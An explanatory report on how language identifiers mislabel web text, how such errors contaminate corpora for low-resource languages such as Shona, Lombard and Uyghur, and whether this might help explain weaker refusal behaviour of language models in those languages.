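# Language identification errors in web crawls and the uneven safety of language models

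## What is language identification, and where does it enter the making of a language model?

Language identification is the automatic labelling of text by language. A program called a language identifier takes a string of characters and returns a label such as "Swahili", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Google designed one well-known identifier, CLD3, to run in the Chrome browser.

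Identifiers also sort the text that language models learn from. A language model is a program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of which comes from the web. Most web pages carry no language label, as Caswell, Breiner and colleagues noted in *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), so a developer who wants a collection of Swahili usually uses an identifier to determine what counts as Swahili.

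### From web page to model

Suppose a clinic in Tanzania posts a web page in Swahili about malaria. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) published a full pipeline for processing pages like this one, along with the resulting collection of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages.

The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. FineWeb2 uses 96 of these snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. A blocklist of web addresses first removes adult sites. A program then extracts the text from each page's code. Common Crawl also offers text that is already extracted, but it is cluttered with leftover menus, so *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, does not use it.

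FineWeb2 next labels each document by language. An identifier built with fastText, a text-classification library, first scores every document for English, and the pipeline removes those that score at least 0.65, about 40% of the total. A broader identifier called GlotLID then sorts the other 60%, including the clinic's page, into some 1,900 categories. If a language has no category of its own, the pipeline either drops its pages or labels them as another language.

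The label comes with a confidence score, and the pipeline discards the document if the score is below a threshold. Two older collections, mC4 and CC-100, used the same threshold for every language, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Penedo and colleagues set a threshold for each language at one standard deviation below its median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. They chose this rule after training small models on text filtered at different thresholds. Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili models did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili.

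Most later steps depend on the label. The pipeline groups near-copies within each language and keeps one page from each group. It then applies quality filters, which drop pages with too much repetition or an unusual average word length. It sets these limits separately for each language, since Chinese words are short and German words are long. A page must also contain at least two of the labelled language's most common words. If the identifier labels an English page as Swahili, the pipeline tests it against the Swahili limits and common words. This sometimes removes the page, because English text contains few common Swahili words. For many low-resource languages (defined below), FineWeb2 adds a wordlist filter, which keeps a text only if it contains words typical of the labelled language.

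The address blocklist is a crude harm filter. Other projects assess the text itself. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a set of Portuguese models, the developers had a large language model rate documents for toxicity and educational value, then trained small, fast classifiers to imitate those ratings across the whole corpus.

The last step is to decide how much of each text to use. FineWeb2 repeats a page up to ten times if pages with a similar number of copies mostly survived the quality filters. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a corpus and model for the eleven official written languages of South Africa, keeps the natural proportions between languages to avoid wasting scarce text.

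Projects differ in the order of these steps and in the identifier they use. *MoganBert-TR* removes duplicates last and still checks its pages with a 176-language fastText identifier from 2017 that takes up less than a megabyte. Every project uses the output for pretraining, the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Safety training comes later and uses a different, much smaller dataset.

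### How an n-gram identifier works

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes fastText classifiers as the de facto standard for large corpora. GlotLID and OpenLID are both fastText classifiers. HPLT 3.0, which along with FineWeb2 is among the largest multilingual collections, uses OpenLID.

These programs work mainly from character n-grams, which are short runs of letters, and do not parse sentences. As an example, fastText's *Language identification* (2017) splits "skiing" into the three-letter runs "ski", "kii", "iin" and "ing". GlotLID and OpenLID use runs of two to five characters, plus common whole words. During training, the identifier learns a list of 256 numbers (a vector) for each n-gram. To label a text, it averages the vectors of all the n-grams in it, and a linear layer turns that average into one score per language. A function called softmax then converts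 the scores into shares that add up to 1. Under the rule in *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023), the text is labelled with the language that has the largest share, unless that share falls below the threshold, in which case the text stays "undetermined". CLD3 is similar but has an extra layer of neurons between the averages and the scores.

A language identifier might have to classify the phrase "your essay" as English or Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. To keep the sum short, this example uses only the phrase's three four-letter runs, "your", "essa" and "ssay". Caswell and colleagues ranked such runs by frequency in their training text. "Your" was the most common in English but outside the top thousand in Oromo, where "essa" ranked fifth. The scores below are invented to fit that ranking.

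| Four-letter run | Score for English | Score for Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| your | 4 | 0 |
| essa | 1 | 5 |
| ssay | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Share after softmax | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Because the layer is linear, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged vectors. The English share is e^2.33 / (e^2.33 + e^1.67), or 0.66, just enough to pass FineWeb2's threshold for English. Without "your", the scores for "essay" average 1.5 for English and 2.5 for Oromo, so the top label becomes Oromo, with a share of 0.73. Caswell and colleagues found this same confusion in a real crawl.

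A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes the order and context of words into account and can do better, but it is slow. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) timed several identifiers on test sentences. On a laptop-class chip, GlotLID handled 3,127 sentences a second and AfroLID, a Transformer for African languages, handled 66. At those rates, five billion sentences would take about 18 days with GlotLID and 2.4 years with AfroLID, and web documents are usually longer than a sentence. Graphics processors would probably narrow the gap considerably, but they add expense. Penedo and colleagues ruled out Transformers as too slow and expensive at this scale, and Kargaran and colleagues left AfroLID out of their comparison because it was less efficient. The usual compromise is to run the slow identifier second. In *Building Machine Translation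 Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), a Transformer checks only the text that a fast n-gram identifier and wordlists have already let through.

### How to measure an identifier

Four measures come up throughout this subject, and their values can differ widely, even in a single test. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues tested OpenLID on about a thousand professionally translated sentences per language. The results below show how it labeled the sentences from three closely related categories: Chinese in simplified characters, Chinese in traditional characters, and Yue Chinese, the group that includes Cantonese.

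| True category | Labelled Simplified | Labelled Traditional | Labelled Yue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 1,001 | 10 | 0 |
| Traditional | 7 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Yue | 4 | 1,004 | 3 |

Recall is the share of texts in a language that receive its label. For the label "Traditional", it is 1,000 out of 1,012, or 99%. Precision is the share of texts with the label that are in that language. Here it is 1,000 out of 2,014, or 50%, because nearly all the Yue sentences also received this label. The false positive rate is the share of texts in other languages that receive the label. Within this table it is 1,014 out of 2,022, also 50%, though it would be far lower if the table included the other languages in the test. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 66% here.

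The identifier hardly ever uses the label "Yue", so the label's false positive rate is only 0.2%, but its recall is only 0.3%. The identifier is not the only cause of the low recall, since even the four native speakers who inspected the data could not confidently tell formal written Yue from Traditional Chinese.

Precision also depends on how common a language is in the data. Test sets usually contain similar amounts of each language, but the web does not, which is one reason identifiers with excellent test scores can do badly on a crawl.

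Using a general-purpose language model instead does not fix this. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Its F1 score was close to GlotLID's on 76 widely supported languages (92% against 94%) but far lower on African ones (67% against 91%).

### Low-resource languages and safety training

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Bengali and Tamil have many millions of speakers, yet Fedorova and colleagues list both among the languages with surprisingly little identified text in HPLT. Researchers often rate languages on a scale from 0 (least data) to 5 (most), which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020. Of the 188 languages that Burchell and colleagues placed on it, 122 fall in the two lowest classes and 7 in the highest. The available text also tends to come from a narrow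 range of sources. FineWeb2 has a separate collection for each pairing of language and script, and in 70% of these collections, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Developers add safety training after pretraining because training on web text alone does not teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety training uses examples or preferences to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. An example might pair a request for a bomb recipe with a refusal. A preference is two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. People can write this material, or models can produce it. In a method called constitutional AI, a model drafts a harmful answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it, and the two versions make a preference pair.

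Most of this material is in a few languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes existing safety data as centred on English or Chinese. In the nearly 300 publications it covers, English came up almost ten times as often as Chinese. Roughly half of the English-only safety papers never named the language they studied. The companies' own reports show a similar gap. Of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. These figures date from May 2025, and newer models may do better.

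### The hypothesis

Language identifiers often mislabel text in low-resource languages, and models answer harmful requests more readily in many of the same languages than in English. The question of this report is whether the labelling errors could help explain the weaker safety.

Language identification errors could plausibly weaken a model's refusals in some languages. If nearly all the examples of refusal it is trained on are in English, a model can refuse in Swahili only to the extent that it generalizes from them. It learns Swahili largely from documents that an identifier labelled as Swahili. If many of those documents are not Swahili, the model may learn less of the language, and refusal may generalize to it less well.

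This is a hypothesis, and there is little direct evidence for it. Penedo and colleagues showed that the choice of identifier can affect a model. For each of nine languages, they trained one model on text selected by GlotLID and another on text selected by the older 176-language identifier. GlotLID's text gave better results in the higher-resource languages and slightly worse results in the lower-resource ones. But their tests covered reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, not refusals. No published experiment appears to have changed the language labels and then counted how many harmful requests the model answers.

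A shortage of text could leave a model just as weak in a language, even if every label were correct. The languages with the worst labels are often those with the least text, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

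## Why do language identifiers that score well in tests fail on the web?

Caswell and colleagues tried to collect web text in hundreds of languages using an n-gram identifier based on CLD3. Its median F1 score on test sentences was about 97%. They ran it over roughly 100 billion web documents and asked people to check samples of the output for 17 low-resource languages. In the median language, only about 5% of the sentences were in the labeled language.

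Many languages make up such a tiny share of the web that, even with a very low error rate, pages mislabeled as one of these languages far outnumber the pages actually written in it. Identifiers also fail because web pages are full of material that rarely appears in their training data.

### How a tiny error rate ruins a corpus

Suppose the web has N pages and a share x of them are in the language a developer wants. An identifier with recall r correctly labels xrN of those pages. The other (1 − x)N pages are in other languages. If the false positive rate is f, then (1 − x)fN of them wrongly receive the label. Precision is the number of correct pages divided by the number of pages with the label, and N cancels out:

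precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Caswell and colleagues give an example with 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. An identifier with 99% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would find 9,900 of those 10,000, but it would also mislabel about 10 million other pages. Only about one page in a thousand in the resulting corpus would be in the target language.

On a test set with 1,000 sentences in each of 101 languages, the same identifier would have a precision of 99%. It would correctly label 990 of the 1,000 sentences in the target language and wrongly assign that label to only 10 of the 100,000 others.

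For half the corpus to be genuine, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so f must be xr / (1 − x). In the example, this is about one in ten million, a thousandth of the imaginary identifier's rate. As a rule of thumb, half of a corpus is genuine when the false positive rate roughly equals the language's share of the web. The table applies the formula to languages of different sizes, again with 100 billion pages and 99% recall.

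| Pages in the language | Precision if f is 0.01% | Precision if f is 0.002% | Precision if f is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1 million | 9% | 33% | 99% |
| 100 million | 91% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The middle rate is close to the state of the art. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents UniLID, an identifier that splits a text into word pieces and picks the language in which those pieces are most probable. In a test with 1,940 labels, its average false positive rate was about 0.002%, compared with 0.0027% for a fastText classifier trained on the same data.

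A higher confidence threshold lowers the false positive rate, but not nearly enough for the smallest languages. Kargaran and colleagues tested GlotLID on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), a common test set. A threshold of 0.5 lowered its average false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.07%.

They also used real sentences to show the effect of language proportions. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is related to Tibetan and uses the same script. On FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences, GlotLID labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, and 91% of its Dzongkha labels were correct. The researchers then put 100 copies of every Tibetan sentence into the test, to imitate a web with much more Tibetan than Dzongkha. With the same identifier, the 103 errors became 10,300, and the share of those labels that were correct fell to 9%.

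For large languages, the effect is reversed. On GlotLID's test set, only 34% of the sentences labelled Spanish were Spanish. With 100 copies of each Spanish sentence, the figure rose to about 99%.

The Dzongkha case also shows how an average false positive rate can mislead. The 103 errors were about 10% of the Tibetan sentences but only about 0.05% of all the sentences in other languages. The more Tibetan there is on the web, the more the 10% rate matters. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false positive rate against major languages, such as the share of English sentences that an identifier labels as Nigerian Pidgin.

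Errors also tend to be concentrated among labels with little training data. Meister and colleagues found that 1,084 labels, almost all of them in this group, received 32.5% of UniLID's false positives, though only 3.8% of the test sentences belonged to them. UniLID learns only an imprecise model of a language from so few examples, and that model gives a moderate probability to text in many other languages.

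A developer could design an identifier to account for how rare each language is. Caswell and colleagues instead trained theirs on equal amounts of text per language, as if every language were equally common. They wanted high recall, to catch what little text existed in rare languages, and expected training on realistic proportions to be slow and unstable. An identifier trained that way would need evidence favoring the language in their example by about ten million to one before choosing it, so it would probably miss many pages in that language.

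### The kinds of text that get the wrong label

False positives are spread unevenly across labels. Caswell and colleagues noticed that each label in their crawl tended to collect its own kind of misclassified text.

**A widespread related language.** Much of the text labelled Nigerian Pidgin was English, including a product description that promised "a stronger strap for a secure fit". Informal Pidgin is easy to recognise, as in "abeg, you fit help me?" ("please, can you help me?"). But formal phrases such as "Born August 28, 1991" can be identical in the two languages, and there is far more English online.

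Some sentences are valid in more than one language, so they have no single correct label. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects sentences that human annotators judged correct in both of two related languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém", which means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak. OpenLID labelled 91% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, and GlotLID labelled 97% of the shared Portuguese and Galician sentences as Portuguese. Identifiers usually favoured the larger language, though the older fastText identifier favoured Slovak over Czech. This kind of bias helps keep Portuguese out of a Galician corpus, but it also excludes some valid Galician text.

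Identifiers can also miss clues that a reader would notice. "To see" is "videti" in standard Serbian but "vidjeti" in Bosnian and Croatian. Fedorova and colleagues found that identifiers often confused Bosnian and Serbian despite such spellings when a text also contained words found in both languages but not in Croatian. About a fifth of the mislabelled parliamentary speeches they sampled contained nothing that clearly marked them as Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, and even a native speaker would struggle to identify their language.

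**An identifier can mislabel a language it does not cover as a related one.** Most of the text that Caswell and colleagues collected as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their identifier had been trained on these two languages only in Cyrillic, so Uyghur, which also uses Arabic script, was the closest match. This problem persists. Tichý and Libovický converted 10,000 lines of Kazakh from Cyrillic to Arabic script, and fastText, OpenLID, GlotLID and CLD3 all scored an F1 of 0 on them.

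Version 2 of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin script, which it labelled as Bosnian or Croatian. It also had no label for Francoprovençal, a language of France, Italy and Switzerland, and labelled it as Ligurian. Fedorova and colleagues discovered the Francoprovençal error because four Francoprovençal translations in the UDHR test set were mislabelled as Occitan.

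Such errors are hard to avoid because most identifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels. The design of fastText makes this worse, as Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) explain in *GlotCC*. To save memory, fastText assigns n-grams to a limited number of slots, so several can share one. An n-gram that never appeared in training therefore gets the vector of an unrelated n-gram that did. As a result, fastText can label text in a script that was absent from its training data, sometimes with high confidence.

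**Chance overlap of n-grams.** As in the earlier example, the letter sequence "essa" caused English text to be labelled Oromo. A single "essay" may not cause this error, but the crawl contained many pages advertising essays, with sentences like "My geology essay introduction essay on men authoring crosswords". Half of the sentences labelled Oromo contained "essay" at least three times.

Repetition shifts the average and can change the label. With the invented scores from that example, "your essay" was labeled English, but if "essay" appears three times instead of once, the average is 1.86 for English and 2.14 for Oromo, so the label becomes Oromo, with a share of 0.57. A long row of the same letter can have a similar effect. One line, an M followed by dozens of Es, received the label "Pular", a West African language.

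**Broken encodings and computer code.** Reading a file with the wrong character encoding, or extracting text badly from a PDF, produces a jumble of letters and accents. This resembles no language, but the identifier still has to choose a label. In the crawl, it mostly labelled text from bad PDFs as Varhadi, a language of central India. It labelled some text in fonts that do not follow the Unicode standard as Aymara, from the Andes, and some garbled JavaScript as Ilocano, from the Philippines. Even invisible characters can cause a wrong label. The identifier labelled German sentences with "soft hyphens", which mark where a word may break at the end of a line, as Zhuang, a language of southern China.

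Caswell and colleagues used simple pattern searches to estimate how much of each label's text was noise of a given type. These were among the worst cases:

| Type of text | Label | Share of the label's text |
|---|---|---|
| HTML code | Dimli | 93% |
| Badly extracted PDFs | Varhadi | 91% |
| Letters separated by spaces | Lambadi, in Telugu script | 72% |
| Sentences with "essay" | Oromo | 64% |
| Repeated letters | Bodo, in Bengali script | 51% |

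Identifiers can mislabel web text when people use a script as decoration. This affects even languages with their own script, which should be the easiest to identify and on which identifiers get a perfect score in tests. Some Cherokee characters look like Latin letters, and people use them to make English words look more interesting. Others decorate their posts with Balinese letters. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, was an exception. It also has its own script, but nearly 99% of the text labeled as Divehi was genuine.

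Some people write l i k e t h i s for effect. The spaces break up the runs of letters that an n-gram identifier relies on. Most of the text labeled Chechen in the crawl was Russian written this way, and some of the text labeled Sepedi, a South African language, was English. The four identifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.93 out of 1 on a set of English sentences. When Tichý and Libovický put spaces between the letters of those sentences, the fastText identifier's score fell to 0.12 and the other three fell to 0.

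Other kinds of messy spelling cause fewer errors. In the same tests, all four identifiers kept an F1 score above 0.7 on English with digits in place of letters, as in "n00b". Most stayed above 0.8 on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese written without accents.

Fedorova and colleagues call a label a "trash bin" when it accumulates text in none of the languages on an identifier's list, including text that is not language at all. Ligurian was one such label for OpenLID-v2. A trash bin barely affects the average false positive rate across 200 languages, but it can ruin the corpus for its own language.

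### Learning from the Bible, sorting the web

A language identifier needs text whose language is certain. For most low-resource languages, this text comes mainly from religious sources, according to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. One collection of Bible translations covers more than 1,000 languages, far more than most other sources. GlotLID's developers drew mostly on Wikipedia, news sites and religious texts, and generally avoided web crawls because the language labels in crawls are unreliable.

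An identifier trained this way learns the vocabulary and style of scripture along with the language. The web is full of shop listings, football results and comments, which may share few n-grams with a Bible translation. GlotLID's results for Tetum, a language spoken in East Timor, probably show this effect. GlotLID performed well on its own test set, which came from the same sources as its training text, but labelled no sentence in the UDHR test as Tetum.

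The third version of GlotLID had an average false positive rate of 0.0003% on its own test set but 0.03% on UDHR, a hundred times higher. Kargaran and colleagues think the most likely reason is that religious texts dominate the training data for some of the UDHR languages. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because the first test has 2,102 labels and the second has 371, and the same number of errors gives a lower average rate when spread over more labels. If each label had the same number of sentences, these rates would correspond to errors on about 0.6% of sentences in the first test and 11% in the second, which is still a roughly twentyfold increase.

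Religious training text can also affect which genuine pages end up in a corpus. In GlotCC, a web corpus sorted using GlotLID, religious sites supply 44% of the documents in languages with 10 to 99 documents, but about 0.01% in the languages with the most documents. GlotLID may be better at finding religious pages than other pages in languages with few documents. There may also be few other pages to find, since almost all the web text in some minority languages is religious.

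Even text collected specifically to train identifiers can have quirks. Caswell and colleagues asked native speakers to write sentences for some languages. Chechen has a letter called the palochka, which many keyboards lack, and the Chechen sentences had the digit 1 in its place. An identifier trained on them may do badly on pages that use the correct letter.

### CommonLID, a test on web text

Until recently, there was no large test set of web text that covered many small languages and was labeled by people who speak them. CommonLID, which Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released in 2026, contains 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. More than eighty annotators, most of them language-technology researchers, chose languages they knew and highlighted the parts of web documents written in those languages.

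The researchers tested eight identifiers on CommonLID and on clean sentences from FLORES+, a newer version of FLORES-200. The table shows each identifier's average F1 score across the languages it covers, with the number of languages in brackets.

| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText, NLLB version | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
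| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

Every identifier did worse on web text, and GlotLID lost 28 points. CLD2, a simple program from 2013 that was trained on web pages, scored highest. This fits the idea that training text matters, but CLD2 also covers fewer languages, and those may be easier. If identifiers score zero for varieties they don't cover, GlotLID leads with an average of 60.4, and CLD2 gets 49.5.

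Many of GlotLID's errors involve names, lists and references. It labelled a line of football tags in English, including "Champions League" and "Real Madrid C.F.", as Banjar, a language of Borneo. It also labelled a Chinese reference to a report on a national park as Hebrew. Such lines are common on the web but rare in the Bible.

The drop from 96.5 to 68.6 probably overstates the effect of web text, because the two tests cover different sets of languages and CommonLID's labels overlap. Some lines have the general label "Arabic" and others "Standard Arabic" or "Egyptian Arabic", and the automatic scoring can count an answer at the wrong level as an error. Meister and colleagues allowed for this kind of overlap and found that UniLID labelled 85% to 86% of CommonLID lines correctly, depending on the version. That figure is not directly comparable with the F1 averages, which give equal weight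 to every variety rather than every line. Polish, with one line, therefore counts as much in the averages as Uzbek, with 43,189.

In other ways, CommonLID is easier than the web. Speakers could not search billions of random pages for a rare language, so the researchers used existing identifiers to choose documents for them. They sampled Common Crawl with fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID, and added documents from MADLAD-400, a corpus sorted by another identifier. If all of these failed to recognise a page as Hausa, the page had little chance of entering the test as Hausa. The test therefore probably overstates recall, especially for styles of writing that differ from the identifiers' training text. It may also favour the three identifiers used for sampling, which are among the eight compared.

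The researchers also filtered out noisy documents, very short lines and lines with only numbers, web addresses or emoji. This gave annotators text they could label, but it removed much of the junk text found in the corpora of small languages. CommonLID's mix of languages also differs from the web's. English makes up about 7% of its lines, whereas FineWeb2's first step removed about 40% of all documents as English. By the base-rate formula, an identifier's precision for a small language would usually be lower on a real crawl than on CommonLID.

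### Do large language models do better?

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues obtained the GPT-5 scores mentioned earlier by testing GlotLID and four OpenAI models on about 15,000 samples from CommonLID and five other test sets. They gave the OpenAI models a plain instruction to name the language, without including examples or trying to optimise the wording.

| Languages | GlotLID, F1 score | GPT-5, F1 score | GlotLID, false positive rate | GPT-5, false positive rate |
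|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 core languages | 93.5 | 91.8 | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| African languages | 90.6 | 66.6 | 0.05% | 0.29% |
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 70.3 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

On the African languages, GPT-5 had a much lower F1 score than GlotLID and a false positive rate almost six times as high, which would be a serious handicap on a crawl. It was also far more expensive to run. GPT-5 did improve considerably on GPT-4o, which scored 57.3 on the same languages, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

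Specialised programs can also have an advantage on closely related languages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), which describes a set of South Slavic web corpora, reports that a classifier built to tell Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian apart was more reliable than asking large language models to do it.

GlotLID's lead on small languages may be partly an artefact of the tests, though. The combined samples include Bible translations, and GlotLID's training data for many of these languages comes mostly or entirely from the Bible.

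## How much text filed under low-resource languages is something else?

The share of mislabelled text in a low-resource language's corpus ranges from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of it. Caswell and colleagues found a median of about 5% genuine text in corpora from an experimental crawl that is not public. Developers usually train on more heavily filtered datasets, and since 2021 several groups have read samples from these datasets to see what each language's corpus contains. A few also counted pornographic or offensive text, which gives some idea of whether mislabelled text is also harmful.

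### An audit of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues examined 205 corpora from five public datasets. Two, mC4 and OSCAR, hold monolingual text, and developers had already trained language models on both. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, hold sentence pairs for training translation systems, usually with English on one side.

Fifty-one volunteers, who could read about 70 languages between them, took about 100 random lines from each corpus. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of part numbers. In the translation datasets they also marked pairs whose two sentences did not match. Volunteers who could not read a language used dictionaries and web searches. In a check on a few languages, they gave the same label as proficient speakers on 98% of OSCAR lines, but on only 79%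 of CCAligned lines, even when the only choice was correct or not. The volunteers were also lenient with lines that were mostly in the right language, so the true quality is probably somewhat lower than these averages, which count every language equally:

| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct | Wrong language | Not language | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 16% | 11% | 9 |
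| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 11 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 9% | 31% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 3% | 1% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 6% | 2% | 19 |

The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. These totals overstate the errors in the language labels. Of the 87 corpora, 67 come from the translation datasets, where many lines failed only because the paired sentences did not match. The seven OSCAR corpora with no correct lines each had fewer than 90 lines, and the one for Central Bikol, a language of the Philippines, had a single line. The mC4 result is more worrying for language models because some of its bad corpora were large.

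In four mC4 corpora, more than half the lines were in the wrong language. In the corpus for Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, the figure was 58%. Much of that text was Kinyarwanda, a related language of Rwanda and Uganda that the identifier did not cover. The other three corpora were supposed to contain Bulgarian, Chinese and Japanese in Latin letters, but the Japanese one included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. Much of the Hawaiian corpus was Twi, a language of Ghana, which is harder to explain. Languages with many speakers were also affected. Half the lines in the Marathi corpus, which had 7.8 million sentences, were in another language.

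Some wrong labels have sources other than language identifiers. JW300 is a dataset of translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, and 48 of its 417 language codes stand for sign languages. The text under those codes is in a spoken language, usually English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" corpus, for instance, is in English. The likely cause is that the web pages contained videos with sign-language interpretation.

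### Why nobody noticed

According to Kreutzer and colleagues, a quick look at 100 sentences can be enough to find major problems like these, even for someone who does not know the language. But few people had checked, and the overall averages gave them little reason to.

Averaged with every language counted equally, 72% of mC4's lines were correct and 16% were in the wrong language. Counting every sentence equally changes those figures to 93% and 2%, but this second average mostly reflects a few large, clean languages. English alone supplies 36% of mC4's sentences, and the eight largest languages, all nearly perfect, supply 63%. Shona has about 326,000 sentences out of 8.5 billion, so if all of them were in another language, the sentence average would drop by only 0.004 percentage points. Someone reading a random sample of the whole dataset would therefore find few errors.

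The developers' own tests also focused on larger languages. OSCAR's developers trained test models in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian. CCAligned's developers had people check its matched documents in six languages, and over 90% of the matches were correct.

Small corpora were usually worse than large ones. In mC4, the rank correlation between a corpus's size and its share of correct lines was 0.66, where 1 would mean the larger of any two corpora was always cleaner. In OSCAR it was only 0.37. OSCAR's developers had run the identifier on each line rather than on whole documents, which may be why OSCAR contained less text in the wrong language than mC4.

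### Newer datasets

Later datasets inherited some of these errors. CulturaX, for example, is a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR. In their paper on *MC²*, a corpus of minority languages in China, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked the 654 websites that supplied CulturaX's Uyghur text. They found that 16% of the text was Kazakh or Arabic, compared with 33% of the Uyghur text in OSCAR. Caswell and colleagues had reported a similar confusion in 2020.

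Labeling text as the wrong language can contaminate one language's corpus and leave another's empty. Zhang and colleagues counted 18 gigabytes of Kazakh in Cyrillic script in CulturaX and none in the Arabic script that Kazakhs in China use. Yet they recovered 65 megabytes of Kazakh from the Uyghur corpus.

FineWeb2 is much larger and uses a newer identifier, but it had the same kind of problem before its last filter. For each language, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in it and uncommon elsewhere, then measured contamination as the share of documents containing none of these words. Contamination was extremely low for most of the roughly 1,900 languages, but above 10% for about a third. The worst cases were small languages closely related to a large one, where false positives sometimes made up more than 90% of the corpus. The developers applied their wordlist filter to the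 affected third.

This measure can overstate the problem. A genuine document may contain none of the listed words, especially if the list is short or people spell the language in several ways. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) found that most of the documents FineWeb2's filter removed from its creole corpora were in the right creole, or at least in one from the right region. A small portion were in other languages, such as Hiligaynon, from the Philippines. For such creoles, the real contamination was probably well below the measured figure.

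FineWeb2's developers did not apply the wordlist filter below the 10% line, so some text in related languages remains, such as Czech in the Slovak corpus. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent explore the 26.5 million documents of that corpus and write simple rules for finding bad ones. A native speaker judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them. One rule for Czech text matched 0.12% of the corpus, and another for mixed Czech and Slovak matched 0.17%. The speaker confirmed a defect in 53% of the first sample and 81% of the second. The rules surely miss some Czech, but the total is probably small. In the Slovak corpus of a different dataset, HPLT 3.0, readers put the share of wrong-language documents at 0% to 2%.

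That estimate comes from Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, who had native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. In 18 of the languages, at most about 4% of the documents were in the wrong language. The main exception was Bosnian, where around 70% were in another language, mostly Serbian, as expected given OpenLID-v2's missing label. Much of the Asturian corpus was Spanish.

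The results for HPLT 3.0 are encouraging overall, but the choice of languages depended on which readers were available, and most of the 23 are large. The 23 do not include Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) checked 100 random examples from HPLT 3.0's Lombard corpus and found only 12 usable. Most of the rest were in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese.

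Size is therefore a poor guide to how much Lombard a dataset contains. HPLT 3.0 has about 1.6 million Lombard entries, nearly five times as many as Glot500, an older dataset. In the Glot500 sample, 45% of entries were usable. If the samples are representative, HPLT 3.0 has about 190,000 usable entries and Glot500 about 150,000. But each sample had only 100 examples, so it is uncertain which dataset has more usable entries.

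### Text in the right language that is of little use

Correctly labelled text can still be repetitive or unnatural. None of the Lombard examples that Signoroni and Rychlý took from CulturaX were in the wrong language, but 93% were boilerplate. Almost all of these were short, bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and public transport stations.

Most FineWeb2 corpora come mainly from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and 642 of the 1,868 have 100 documents or fewer. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages they inspected.

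Other corpora depend on a few writers. One language activist wrote much of FineWeb2's Mauritian Creole, and much of its Réunion Creole came from one local newspaper.

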